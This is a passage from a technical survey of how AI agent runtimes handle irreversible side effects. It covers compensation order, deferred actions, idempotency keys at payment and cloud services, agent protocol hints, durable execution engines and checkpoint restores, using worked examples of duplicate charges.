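The order of compensations is harder to specify in advance for an agent, because the model chooses its steps as it goes. Perera and colleagues point out that a developer writing the recovery code by hand would have to anticipate every possible path. Their prototype rebuilds the order from a log of the tool calls. SagaLLM, an earlier prototype, keeps the compensations on a stack and runs the most recently added one first.

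### Holding an action back

Some actions are better delayed than compensated for. Gray divides actions into three kinds. When a transaction fails, the system can ignore unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, but it can and must undo protected actions, such as changing a database record. Real actions cannot be undone once they have happened. Gray's examples include dispensing cash and moving an aeroplane's wing surfaces.

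A system handles a real action by writing it to a log and carrying it out only when the transaction commits. If the transaction fails first, the system discards the log entry and the action never happens. In the trip example, the runtime would queue the confirmation email while it books the flight, the hotel and the car. When the car booking fails, the runtime would delete the email, so the employee never receives a false confirmation.

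Research on rollback recovery, in which programs restart from a saved state after a crash, has a closely related rule called output commit. The system may release an effect to the outside world only when no failure can force it to roll back the state that produced the effect.

Suppose the runtime saves its state at 10:00. At 10:02 the model chooses the Station Hotel, and the runtime emails the name to the employee. At 10:03 the runtime crashes, before it has booked the room or saved its state again. It restarts from the 10:00 state and calls the model again, and the model chooses the Park Hotel. The email now names a hotel that the agent never books. To follow the output-commit rule, the runtime must save the choice of the Station Hotel before it sends the email, and use the saved choice after a restart.

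Output commit protects against a crash that erases the runtime's record of why it acted, while Gray's deferral protects against a later step that makes the action wrong. Gating an agent's email means holding it back until it is certain that the email will not have to be undone. This requires both rules, so before the email is sent, the runtime must have saved its state and the bookings that the email confirms must be final.

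Gating does not prevent duplicates if the runtime crashes while releasing the email. Gray gives each deferred action a sequence number so the system can discard repeats, but an outside email service would have to recognise that number, as with any idempotency key.

Gating also has a drawback, because a queued action produces no real reply. This is harmless for a confirmation, but an agent that needs to ask a hotel about step-free access before booking has to send that email at once. An agent that treats "queued" as "sent" may also tell the employee to check their inbox for a message that hasn't been sent.

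### Where the step of no return belongs

The order of the steps can prevent a saga from getting stuck. A saga is stuck when a step has failed permanently and an earlier step has no compensation, because it can then go neither forward nor back. To prevent this, every step before the last one that can fail permanently must be compensable. That last step needs no compensation itself, because every step after it will succeed if the system retries it often enough, so the saga never has to go back.

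This gives a general order in which the runtime first runs the steps it can compensate for, then at most one step of no return, and then steps it can repeat until they succeed. Garcia-Molina and Salem's basic saga is the special case in which the step of no return comes last, so the saga has no compensating step *C*ₙ.

The confirmation email belongs in the final group. It is irreversible, but the runtime can keep trying to send it, preferably with a key so that the employee receives only one copy. The runtime should check that the address exists first, since retrying won't help if it doesn't.

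The firm can use the same reasoning to avoid the hotel's fee if the rental company also allows free cancellation. We can see this by comparing two orders for the trip.

| What fails | Flight, hotel, email, car | Flight, car, hotel, email |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight | No loss | No loss |
| Hotel | No loss | No loss |
| Car | $60 fee and a false confirmation | No loss |

In the second order, the agent never has to cancel the hotel because of a failed booking, since it already has the flight and the car when it books the room. The hotel could even be non-refundable. It is therefore best to put the step that is most expensive to undo last among the steps that can fail, unless another step needs its result. For example, if the agent cannot choose a rental location without knowing which hotel it has booked, the firm may have to accept the risk of a fee.

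This order protects the firm only if the runtime can determine whether the step of no return succeeded. If the request for a non-refundable room times out, the runtime may or may not have paid for the room, so it cannot safely cancel the flight or send the confirmation. An idempotency key or a reliable status lookup is therefore most useful at this step.

### Two irreversible effects

If a trip has two steps that cannot be undone and either may fail, no order of booking is safe. Suppose the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable, and either may be sold out. Whichever the agent books first, the other may turn out to be unavailable, leaving the firm with a booking it has paid for and cannot use. Checking availability beforehand reduces the risk but does not remove it, because another customer may take the last seat or room after the check.

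Sending both requests at once does not help either. In any run where both bookings succeed, at least one company, say the airline, must have sold its product without knowing that the other had done so. If the hotel instead sells its last room to somebody else just before the agent's request arrives, the airline still receives exactly the same messages and sells the ticket, but the hotel refuses. This argument applies to any runtime that can only send ordinary booking requests, however good its planning.

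A commit protocol changes what the services themselves do. Gray compares the standard one, two-phase commit, to a wedding. A coordinator first asks each participant whether it is prepared to commit. A participant that answers yes gives up its right to back out on its own. If all answer yes, the coordinator tells them to commit; otherwise it tells them to abort. In the trip, the hotel would have to set the room aside before the airline sold the ticket, so the hotel could no longer refuse at the last moment.

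Two-phase commit ensures only that the two companies never reach opposite decisions. It does not solve the two generals' problem, because it sets no deadline by which both must have acted. If the coordinator crashes after the hotel has answered yes, the hotel must hold the room until it learns the decision, and few hotels would let an unknown customer's software block a room indefinitely.

Mullen's *Atomic commitment in multidatabase systems* proves a general version of this trade-off for transactions that span several independently run databases. No system can guarantee that such transactions commit everywhere or nowhere unless it restricts which transactions it allows or reduces the databases' autonomy. The ordering rule for sagas restricts transactions because it allows at most one step of no return. Two-phase commit reduces autonomy because a participant that has voted yes can no longer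 decide for itself.

A temporary hold is a practical compromise. Suppose the airline and the hotel each hold a booking for 15 minutes, and the agent obtains both holds before confirming either. This removes the risk that the hotel is full when the agent asks for the room, but a smaller risk remains. If the agent confirms the flight in the fourteenth minute and then loses its connection for two minutes, the hold on the room expires and somebody else may book the room. A hold without an expiry would remove this risk but bring back the problem of the blocked room.

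A runtime that gates two irreversible actions therefore still has to release them one at a time. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limit in Atomix, which reports a partial commit to the operator if one release succeeds and a later one keeps failing. The limit does not apply to a non-refundable booking followed by an email, because the runtime can retry the email until it goes out.

### Four classes of effects

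A runtime's plan has to account for how hard an effect would be to undo and whether the action can be delayed. Atomix uses a similar division to determine when to run each tool call.

| Class | Meaning | Example | How the runtime should handle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | A later action restores everything that matters to the task | A flight with free cancellation | Run it early, and compensate if a later step fails |
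| Reversible at a cost | A later action cancels most of the effect but leaves a loss | A hotel with a $60 cancellation fee | Run it after the steps most likely to fail |
| Deferrable | No other step needs the result, so the runtime can queue the action | A confirmation email before it goes out | Hold it until the bookings are final |
| Irreversible | No available later action cancels the effect | A non-refundable ticket, or an email that somebody has read | Allow at most one that may fail, after every step that may have to be undone |

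The class depends on the specific action and can change over time, so the tool's name is not enough to determine it. The same booking tool can sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets. A hotel room may be free to cancel until Friday, cost $60 to cancel on Saturday and be non-refundable on Sunday. An agent that waits over the weekend for someone to approve the car may no longer be able to undo the trip as planned.

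The two ways of misclassifying an action have very different consequences. If the runtime treats a refundable flight as irreversible, it books the flight later than necessary and may pay a higher fare. If it treats a non-refundable flight as refundable, it may buy the ticket first, and the mistake will emerge only when it tries to cancel. When the terms are unclear, the runtime should treat the action as irreversible, and either leave it until last or ask a person before going ahead.

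## What services promise about repeated requests

An idempotency key is most useful at a step the runtime cannot undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. Li's proof that keys make retries safe assumes an ideal service. Real services offer narrower guarantees, which vary by provider.

*Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (Helland, 2012) applies the end-to-end argument to TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. TCP discards duplicate packets within one connection, but it cannot link a request to a repeat sent over a new connection.

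### An idempotency key step by step

Suppose the firm's runtime charges the customer $200 for invoice 1041, this time with a key.

1. The runtime generates a random key and saves it with the exact request before sending anything.
2. It sends the request with the key in a header.
3. The payment service finds no record of this key for the firm, so it claims the key and records what the request contains.
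4. The service charges the card and saves the result under the key.
5. The network loses the reply.
6. After thirty seconds, the runtime sends the same request with the same key.
7. The service finds the key, checks that the contents match and returns the saved result without charging the card.

If the repeat arrives during step 4, Stripe refuses it with code 409 (conflict). The runtime should then wait and send the same request with the same key, because Stripe warns that a new key can start a second operation. Stripe also adds a header to replayed responses, so the runtime can record that an earlier attempt produced the result.

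Step 7 returns the original result instead of an error such as "resource already exists". In *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs*, which describes Amazon's approach, Featonby (2021) explains that the error would also prevent a duplicate, but the client could not tell whether its own request or somebody else's had created the resource. A model that reads such an error might also pick a different name and try again, which would create a duplicate.

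### Saving the key and the charge together

Step 4 is the hardest to build, because the service may crash between charging the card and saving the result. The AWS Compute Blog describes this fault in functions that carry out several operations. If one succeeds and an error follows, the function never saves the key, so the next call repeats the operation that succeeded. The blog recommends inserting a lock as soon as the request arrives. A lock stops two copies of the request from running at once, but if the service crashes while holding it, the lock alone doesn't show whether the charge went through.

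Featonby therefore requires the service to record the key and make all of the request's changes in a single transaction.

*Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2015) describes RIFL, a system that returns the earlier result when a client retries a completed request, even with data spread over many servers. Each client numbers its requests. When a server changes data, it saves the new value and a completion record containing the request's number and result in one atomic step. After a crash, the system recovers both or neither. If the data moves to another server, the completion record moves with it, so the new server can still return the earlier result to a retry sent there.

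RIFL also has a better rule for deleting old records than a fixed time limit. Each client reports which replies it has received, and the server then deletes the completion records for those requests. Each client also holds a lease that it must keep renewing. If the client disappears, the lease expires and the server can delete its remaining records. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a fast storage system, RIFL added 530 nanoseconds, or about 4%, to a write that otherwise took 13.5 microseconds.

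RIFL requires the completion record and the change to be in the same storage system, so it cannot cover a charge made by an outside card network. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* likewise distinguishes the easier case, in which a request changes only the service's own database.

### Stripe's two sets of terms

Stripe's API has two versions with different rules for keys. Most operations, including creating a charge, belong to v1. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that under v1, Stripe saves the status code and body of the first response once the operation has started to run. Every repeat with the same key gets that response, even if it is a 500 error. If Stripe rejects a request before the operation starts, for example because a parameter is invalid, it saves nothing, so the client can still retry. If a repeat has different parameters from the original, Stripe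 returns an error.

Stripe saves errors as well as successful responses, so retrying may never complete the charge. If an operation fails halfway and returns a 500, retrying with the same idempotency key returns the same 500 for as long as Stripe keeps the key, while retrying with a new key may charge the customer twice. Li's policy of repeating until an acknowledgement arrives doesn't work here, because the 500 doesn't show whether the charge went through.

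Stripe advises developers to settle such cases by looking up the charge, inspecting the request in Stripe's dashboard and using webhooks, which are notifications sent to the firm's server. After an incident, Stripe tries to reconcile failed operations and sends webhooks for anything it creates. It does not guarantee that this will resolve every operation, and the saved 500 never changes. A runtime that receives only replies to its own requests could therefore miss a charge that appears later. Stripe recommends putting the firm's own identifier, such as 1041, in the request's metadata so that the firm can match a late charge to its invoice.

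Stripe keeps v1 keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them. Once a key is deleted, reusing it starts a new operation. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe tells developers not to retry with either the old key or a new one until they have reconciled the outcome, and to contact Stripe support if they can't. The runtime therefore needs to save the time of the first attempt along with the key.

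According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, repeating a request within 30 days reruns work that failed or partly failed and returns the new result instead of the saved error. If the work can no longer succeed, the reply explains why. Stripe generates a key if the client doesn't send one, but it can't then recognize a second request without a key as a repeat of the first, so the runtime still has to supply its own.

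But v2 also makes checking harder. Its lists are eventually consistent by default, so a new item may take time to appear, whereas top-level lists in v1 are up to date immediately. This makes v2 worse than v1 for a runtime that relies on lookups, but better for one that relies on keys.

### Launching a server on Amazon

An agent renting a virtual server from Amazon's EC2 service can avoid launching a second one by accident if it sends an idempotency key, which EC2 calls a client token. If the developer doesn't supply a token, Amazon's software generates one and reuses it for its own retries. Repeating a launch request with the same token and parameters succeeds without starting another server, but reusing the token with different parameters usually produces an error.

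According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, a token prevents duplicates only within one region or, if the request specifies an availability zone (a separate group of data centres), only within that zone. Suppose an agent asks for a server in one zone, gets a timeout and tries another zone with the same token. If both requests succeed, the firm pays for two servers.

Looking for the server can also mislead the agent. EC2 may return a "not found" error for a newly launched server. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that the server may exist despite this error. If the same error follows a request to shut a server down, the server may still be running. AWS recommends repeating the query, waiting a couple of seconds at first and gradually increasing the wait to a few minutes. An agent that takes the first "not found" as proof would launch a second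 server or leave an unwanted one running.

EC2 labels each server with the token of the request that created it. When a lookup finds a server, the runtime can therefore tell whether its own request created it or a colleague launched an identical one. The label doesn't help to prove that a server is absent, because a missing entry may still appear later.

Amazon's EC2 also keeps a token for the server's lifetime plus an interval that should be long enough for any late request to arrive. Featonby describes a retry that arrives after somebody has shut the server down. EC2 returns a response saying that the server has been terminated, and does not launch a new one. This retention rule suits servers better than it would suit payments, because servers have a clear end.

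The advice about errors differs as well.

| Terms | How long a key protects repeats | What to expect after a 500 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe API v1 | At least 24 hours | A repeat returns the saved error |
| Stripe API v2 | 30 days | A repeat runs the failed work again |
| EC2 launches | The server's lifetime plus an interval | AWS advises repeating the request, with growing waits |

Retrying server errors with the same key is therefore good advice for EC2 and Stripe v2, but if Stripe v1 has saved an error, the retry will only return that error again. A runtime needs each tool's rules for repeated requests, and a model's general knowledge of web services is a poor substitute.

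### HTTP methods and an unfinished standard

The HTTP standard counts GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, PUT and DELETE as idempotent. It does not count PATCH, which changes part of a record.

An idempotent request can still do harm if it arrives late. Suppose the runtime sends a PUT request that sets invoice 1041 to "sent", but the request is delayed. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper notices a mistake and cancels the invoice. The delayed request then arrives and sets it back to "sent". If the service supports conditional requests, the runtime can prevent this by using one. The service then applies the change only if the invoice has not changed since the runtime last read it.

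The Idempotency-Key header, which would make POST and PATCH requests safe to repeat, as PUT requests are by definition, has no finished standard. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is an IETF working group draft. Its latest version was published on 22 October 2026 and expires on 25 April 2027 unless replaced. The draft recommends code 400 when a required key is missing, 422 when a client reuses a key with different contents, and 409 when the original request is still running. It sets no minimum time for keeping keys, but a service must publish its rules, including any expiry.

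A client may send a key to any service, but Jena and colleagues caution that it cannot assume the service will honour the key unless it knows this in advance. A runtime that adds the header to every request would therefore be protected only at some services, and the responses might not show which ones. Services also differ in how they accept the key. According to the draft's list of implementations, Stripe and Adyen use the Idempotency-Key header, PayPal uses the PayPal-Request-Id header, and Square recommends a field in the request body.

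### What agent protocols add

A Model Context Protocol server often connects the model to services like these. The server can describe each tool with optional annotations. If a tool has none, the client should make the most cautious assumptions about it. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) lists these defaults.

| Annotation | What it describes | Default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
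| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, not just additive | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

These annotations do not bind the server. The specification calls them hints, does not guarantee their accuracy and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol blog stresses that they do not enforce anything, and that guarantees belong in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. Many servers omit the annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

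Even an accurate hint doesn't give enough information to decide whether to retry a payment. `idempotentHint` covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, and a model may change the arguments when it retries. The hint also can't express a condition such as "safe for 24 hours if the call includes a key". Similarly, a server could reasonably use `destructiveHint` to mark sending an email as non-destructive, because it adds a message and deletes nothing, even though the email can't be unsent.

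The hints also describe a whole tool, but one booking tool may sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets. The group working on Model Context Protocol annotations lists hints that change between calls among its open questions.

The Model Context Protocol's rules on retries fit poorly with its cautious defaults. A client must send a request again after a broken stream, with no exception for tools that are unsafe to repeat. The rule may only be meant to settle how a client retries, not whether it should, but a developer who follows it literally would repeat a charge that had already gone through. The standard headers in the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) give the protocol version, the method and the tool's name. None of them identifies the intended action, so a server that requires a key has to take it as one of the tool's arguments.

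A client may also repeat a call as a normal part of its exchange with the server. If a tool needs confirmation from the user, the server returns a request for it, and the client sends the original call again with the answer. A server therefore cannot discard every repeated call as a duplicate. If the tool charges a card, the server should ask for confirmation before making the charge, because otherwise the second call may charge the card again.

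For long-running work, an optional extension lets the server return a task handle, which the client uses to check the task's status. This works well for a slow charge, since the client can reconnect and check again. But the network can lose the reply that contains the handle. The extension's latest version removes the method for listing tasks, so a client that never received the handle cannot find it that way.

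OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (2025), a standard for buying from online shops through AI agents, includes an Idempotency-Key header in its checkout requests. The shop still has to store the key correctly and for long enough to recognize a repeated request.

### How keys fail when a model makes the calls

A runtime can follow a service's terms and still lose protection against duplicate requests if the key depends on what the model writes. One AWS software library builds keys from a hash, a short code computed from a request's contents, and lets developers include the whole request or only some fields. If the hash covers the payment note and the model rewords that note when retrying, the retry gets a new key and the customer pays twice.

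Leaving out the note helps, but the developer still has to pick fields that identify a charge. The invoice number and amount are enough if customers always pay each invoice in a single payment. If a customer pays invoice 1041 in two instalments of $100, the second instalment gets the same key as the first, so the service never collects it.

A key can also fail because the runtime or the model creates a new one for the retry. This happens easily when the tool generates the key, since each call from the model then produces a new one. Both requests look correct in the log because each has a valid random key, but the service treats them as separate requests. In Li's experiments with a key available on every write, all remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

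Letting the model copy the old key into the new call is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that one model often failed to reuse the valid key when the prompt also contained a wrong key labelled as a "recovery key".

The third failure is expiry, when the service no longer recognizes the original key. Some services keep keys for much less than a day. Nuvei, a payment company, keeps them for 15 minutes, and Chargebee, which handles subscription billing, keeps them for 30. Suppose a charge through Nuvei times out at 12:00 and the runtime asks the bookkeeper whether to try again. The bookkeeper is at lunch and doesn't approve the retry until 12:40. The runtime then sends the original request with the original key, and Nuvei treats it as a new payment. Asking the bookkeeper made the retry less safe because the key expired before the answer came.

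### One key for each intended action

The runtime can avoid the first two failures by creating a key for each charge the firm intends and saving it with the request. The table compares this with other ways of choosing a key. It covers the case where the original charge went through, and the service still has the key and checks the contents of repeated requests.

| Source of the key | The model rewords the retry | The customer owes two identical charges | The runtime restarts and sends the original request again |
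| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the whole request | Two charges | One is never made | One charge |
| New random key for each call | Two charges | Both are made | Two charges |
| Invoice number | An error, but only one charge | One is never made | One charge |
| Random key saved for each intended charge | One charge | Both are made | One charge |

The last row shows one charge after rewording because the runtime sends the saved request instead of the reworded one. A random key is also more secure than a readable one such as "invoice-1041". Jena and colleagues warn that attackers may guess simple keys and use them to retrieve other clients' saved results, unless the service also checks who is making the request.

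This design works only if the runtime can identify which calls belong to the same charge. That is easy when the firm's billing software sets the charge before the model starts. It can create a record with the customer, the amount, the invoice and a key, and the tool can require the model to refer to that record. If the bookkeeper asks the agent the next day to bill the customer again, the request leads to the same record, which also contains the time of the first attempt. The runtime can use that time to determine whether the key is still valid or whether it has to check the payment some other way.

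Repeated charges are harder to recognize when the model decides during the task what to charge. No record exists in advance, so the runtime has to create one at the first call and guess whether a later call repeats it. Comparing the amounts is not enough, since a model might respond to a timeout on a $200 charge by trying two charges of $100. A cautious runtime would hold every further charge to that customer until it confirms the outcome of the first. This may delay a payment the customer owes, but for most firms that is a smaller problem than charging somebody twice.

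## What agent runtimes remember after a crash

A saved key prevents a duplicate of the firm's charge only if the runtime still has the key when it retries. An agent's task can run for hours or wait days for an approval, and in that time the machine may crash or an engineer may restart it. A runtime that keeps everything in memory then loses the key, the saved request and any record of having charged the card.

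Agent runtimes usually recover from crashes through durable execution. The runtime keeps a journal, a durable record of what it tried and the results it received, and uses it to resume the task.

### Running a task from a journal

Many durable execution engines recover by running the program again. Vanlightly (2025), in a series on the theory of durable execution, divides such a program into control flow, which must be deterministic (take the same path every time), and side effects, which must tolerate duplication. For the firm's task, it works like this:

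1. Before each tool call, the runtime writes its intention to the journal, including the exact request and its key.
2. It calls the tool.
3. It writes the result to the journal and moves on to the next step.
4. If the runtime crashes, a new process starts the program from the top.
5. At each step that has a result in the journal, the new process uses that result and does not call the tool.
6. At the first step without a result, it starts making real calls again.

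Suppose the runtime crashes just after recording the payment confirmation. The new process finds invoice 1041 and then the confirmation in the journal and sends the email, so the customer gets one invoice, one charge and one email.

### The gap between the effect and its record

A crash two seconds earlier has a different result if the charge has no key.

| Time | What happens | Journal entry for the charge | Charges on the card |
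| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | The runtime records its intention | Intended | 0 |
| 10:00:01 | The payment service charges the card | Intended | 1 |
| 10:00:02 | The confirmation arrives, and the runtime crashes before saving it | Intended | 1 |
| 10:00:30 | A new process finds no result and charges the card | Intended | 2 |

If the runtime had crashed at 10:00:00, before sending anything, the journal would look the same. The actual crash is another case of a lost acknowledgement, but here the reply was lost inside the firm's own computer. If the journal contains an idempotency key, the new process can use it to repeat the request safely. Without one, the unfinished step takes effect at least once if the process repeats it, and at most once if the process skips it.

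The gap lasts from when the runtime sends the request until it has saved the result to disk. This includes the whole time the payment service takes to answer, so a faster disk barely shortens the gap. Suppose a runtime makes 1,000 charges a day, one at a time, and each takes two seconds. It spends 2,000 of the day's 86,400 seconds in the gap, so about one crash in 43 will leave a charge with an unknown outcome.

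### Why the journal must include the model's replies

Replay works only if the program reaches the same steps in the same order. AWS's *Determinism during replay* explains that on AWS's engine, a finished step returns its stored result, while code outside the steps runs again and must produce the same values. A call to a language model won't reliably produce the same values. The model may create the invoice and then charge the card on the first run, but start with the charge on the second. An engine that matches results to steps by position would then return an invoice number as the result of the charge, unless it detected the mismatch and stopped.

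Setting a model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the likeliest next word, but rounding differences in graphics processors can still change the output, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence*. They had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by a reference number, then restored the agent to a point before the transfer. The money went out twice in all ten trials, while ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. The test was small, and the agent generated a new reference for each attempt. A reference saved before the restore point would have prevented the duplicates.

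To follow the output-commit rule, the runtime should therefore treat each model call as a step and save the reply before acting on it. If a crash occurs after the model replies but before the runtime saves the reply, the runtime can call the model again. This takes some extra computation but does no harm, because nobody outside the runtime has acted on the lost reply.

AWS's *Idempotency and retries* tells developers to generate idempotency keys inside a step, because a key generated outside one changes on replay.

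### What the engines guarantee for outside calls

Temporal is a durable execution engine that calls each outside operation an activity. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, an activity with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once", but it "may be executed multiple times". If an activity charges a customer, the workflow's history will contain one completed charge, even though the customer may have been charged twice. Temporal's *Life Without Idempotency* uses the plainer phrase "at least once".

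Temporal describes the same crash as the table above. The worker, the program running the activity, finishes its job and crashes just before notifying the Temporal server, which then retries the activity. The server can't detect a crash directly, so it waits for a timeout, and a slow worker may still be charging the card when the next attempt starts. Temporal suggests building an idempotency key from the IDs of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same across retries. The key differs between runs, however, so if the bookkeeper starts a new run for invoice 1041, the payment service will treat it as a new charge. According to Temporal's *Execution Guarantees of Activities*, an activity runs at most once if the developer turns retries off.

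LangGraph, a framework made by LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. LangChain's *Durable execution* explains that a graph resumes at the beginning of the node where it stopped. Developers can wrap individual operations in tasks. LangGraph reuses the stored results of finished tasks but reruns any task that started and did not finish.

How much progress LangGraph can recover after a crash also depends on a setting. In "sync" mode it saves its state before starting the next step. In "async" mode it saves while the next step runs, so a crash may lose the latest record. In "exit" mode it saves only when the graph finishes, fails or pauses for a person. A process crash in that mode loses all progress since the run began or last paused, and running the task again would repeat the invoice, the charge and the email.

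LangGraph can also repeat a charge without a crash. When a node pauses to ask a person something, the answer restarts the node from the beginning, "so any code before the interrupt runs again", as LangChain warns in its guide to interrupts. If a node charges the card and then asks the bookkeeper to check the email's wording, it will charge the card again when the bookkeeper replies. LangChain advises developers to put side effects after the pause or in a separate node, and to read prices, stock and policies again after a long pause.

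AWS's engine lets the developer choose, for each step, whether the code runs again after an interruption. By default, the engine starts saving a record that the step has begun, runs the code without waiting for the save to finish, and reruns the step if it is interrupted. In the other mode, the engine waits until the record is saved before running the code, and after an interruption it raises an error instead of rerunning the code. This protection applies to each retry attempt separately, and a retry would run the code again, so for a card charge the developer must also turn retries off.

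This combination guarantees that the step runs at most once, although AWS says it "runs exactly once end-to-end". If the program crashes after saving the start record but before contacting the payment service, the card is never charged. AWS also advises treating a duplicate-request error as a success, since it usually means that the first attempt worked. This is risky with Stripe, whose 409 error can mean that the first request is still running and may yet fail.

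Temporal's *LangGraph integration* describes how a LangGraph agent can run on Temporal, which then handles durability. The agent's outside calls still run as Temporal activities, so combining the engines does not remove the gap.

In *How do you retry an agent step without repeating its side effect?*, the software company Akka says that a retry checks whether the runtime has recorded the call as executed. If it has, the runtime reuses the result, and if not, it makes the call. Followed literally, this rule produces the second charge in the table, because the first charge went through but was never recorded. Akka also says that when a call's outcome is truly unknown, its runtime marks the call as unresolved and hands it to a person. To do that, the runtime has to record the start of each call as well as its completion.

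### What has been proved for Azure Durable Functions

In *Durable Functions*, Burckhardt, Gillum and colleagues (2021) proved what Microsoft's engine of that name can guarantee. They started with an ideal model in which nothing fails and every step happens exactly once. Their next model adds failures, with a durable store and workers that may crash or do the same work twice. They proved that an application in this model behaves as it would in the ideal one, which they call observably exactly-once execution. A further model adds recording and replay, and they proved it equivalent to the model with failures as long as the workflow code is deterministic.

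The proof depends on an atomic commit, in which a worker saves both its new state and its changes to the message queues, or neither. *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* (2021) notes that Durable Functions allows several workers to process the same item at once, because only one can commit. The other workers' results never appear in the store.

However, if those workers also charged a card, the charges remain. The theorem covers only the application's internal state, meaning its stored data, its queues and the progress of its workflows. *Reliable Actors with Retry Orchestration* says the key assumption is that all observable state is kept in one store that the runtime manages and can update atomically. A payment company's database is not in that store. An answer on Microsoft's support forum confirms that an activity runs again if the application crashes before recording it, so a customer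 can be billed twice even if the system satisfies the theorem.

### Writing the effect and the record together

A runtime can close the gap if it can save an effect and its record in a single write. *Fault-tolerant and Transactional Stateful Serverless Workflows (extended version)* (Zhang, Cardoza and colleagues, 2020) describes Beldi, a library for small cloud functions that keep their data in a database. Like RIFL, Beldi saves a log record of each operation in the same atomic step as the data it changes. A background process restarts unfinished runs. A restarted run skips any operation already in the log and uses the logged result, so each operation takes effect exactly once.

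If the firm keeps its invoices in its own database, it can create invoice 1041 and record that step as done in one write. In tests on Amazon's cloud, the median request took 2.4 to 3.3 times as long with Beldi as without it when the system was fully loaded, and less than twice as long under light load. Beldi also needs a database with atomic updates and up-to-date reads, and developers must route every externally visible operation through its library. Its guarantees therefore don't extend to a payment company that doesn't use it.

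The transactional outbox is a simpler design for a database change that has to trigger a message. If the runtime marks invoice 1041 as paid and crashes before sending the confirmation email, the invoice stays marked as paid but the customer gets no email. With an outbox, the runtime marks the invoice and adds the email to an outbox table in the same transaction, so a crash leaves either both changes or neither. A separate program, the relay, reads the table, sends each message and marks it as sent.

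Even with the outbox, the relay may crash after sending an email but before marking it as sent, and then send it again after restarting. The firm therefore needs a mail service that detects repeated message IDs, as well as one database for both tables. Like gating, the outbox suits emails better than card charges, because the task has to wait for the result of a charge.

### Restoring the agent without the world

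Replay brings a task forward to the point where it stopped. Many agent systems can also return the task to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of some of its state, so that the agent can try a different approach. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such systems and sorted them by what a checkpoint restores.

| What the checkpoint restores | Examples | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
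| The conversation and workflow progress | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files, running programs and outside services |
| Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, files outside the project and outside services |
| A whole sandbox, including its files, memory and running programs | E2B | Outside services, and agent state stored outside the sandbox |

None of them restores the payment service. If the firm's agent charges the card after a checkpoint and then returns to that checkpoint, it loses its record of the charge, but the charge stands. Wu and colleagues call this an unrecorded external effect, and it can cause problems besides duplicates. In one of their examples, an agent asks a cloud provider for a new credential and returns to a checkpoint before noting the credential's ID. It asks again, receives another credential and manages only that one,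 so the first remains active and nobody knows to revoke it.

A checkpoint may also be out of date by the time it is restored. An agent that restores last week's staff list may send a confidential document to somebody who has since left. The agent's task history can also fail to match its files. Cline lets the user restore the two separately, so the history may still show that tests passed on a fix the files no longer contain.

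Wu and colleagues checked 347 recorded tasks on each of five systems (1,735 combinations) and found that recovery failures were common, though the kinds differed between systems. Zheng and colleagues collected user reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and found problems with repeated or leftover side effects in every one. None enforced exactly-once tool calls. Such reports show that the problem is widespread, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

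Restoring a checkpoint can also restore a permission the agent has already used. Suppose the bookkeeper gives the agent a single-use approval for a refund. The agent saves a checkpoint, makes the refund and later returns to the checkpoint. It now holds the approval again and has no record of using it. If the refund service checks only that the approval is genuine, the service will accept it again, perhaps for a different customer. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted it again in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

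That list has to be stored somewhere the restore does not roll back. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program for storing passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored Vault's database. The restore had rolled back the system that was supposed to record that the token was spent.

### Keeping unresolved effects on record

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that researchers have focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how they recover it. Two recent designs address recovery directly but treat outside effects very differently.

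*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and its project files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the summary to the context. On 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%.

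Zhuang and colleagues also tested a version that restored the context but not the files. It succeeded on only 43.9% of tasks, which is worse than never rewinding. An agent that uses a payment service faces a similar mismatch when it rewinds, because its context is restored but the service's state is not. The test involved files, not payments, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that rewinding is harmless when some effects remain.

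AgentRewind restores the steps before the checkpoint from its log without running them again, so their outside effects don't repeat. It cannot undo network requests made after the checkpoint, and the restored context no longer includes them. The agent's summary, which the model writes, can record these requests, but if it leaves out the $200 charge, the resumed agent may make the charge again.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) makes the runtime responsible for recording outside calls. Before a call, the runtime uses one transaction to save the intended action and reserve any single-use permission. It checks the permission again just before sending the request, then records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. After a crash, its response depends on how far the call got.

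| What the runtime finds on restart | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| No saved intention | Nothing, because it sent no request |
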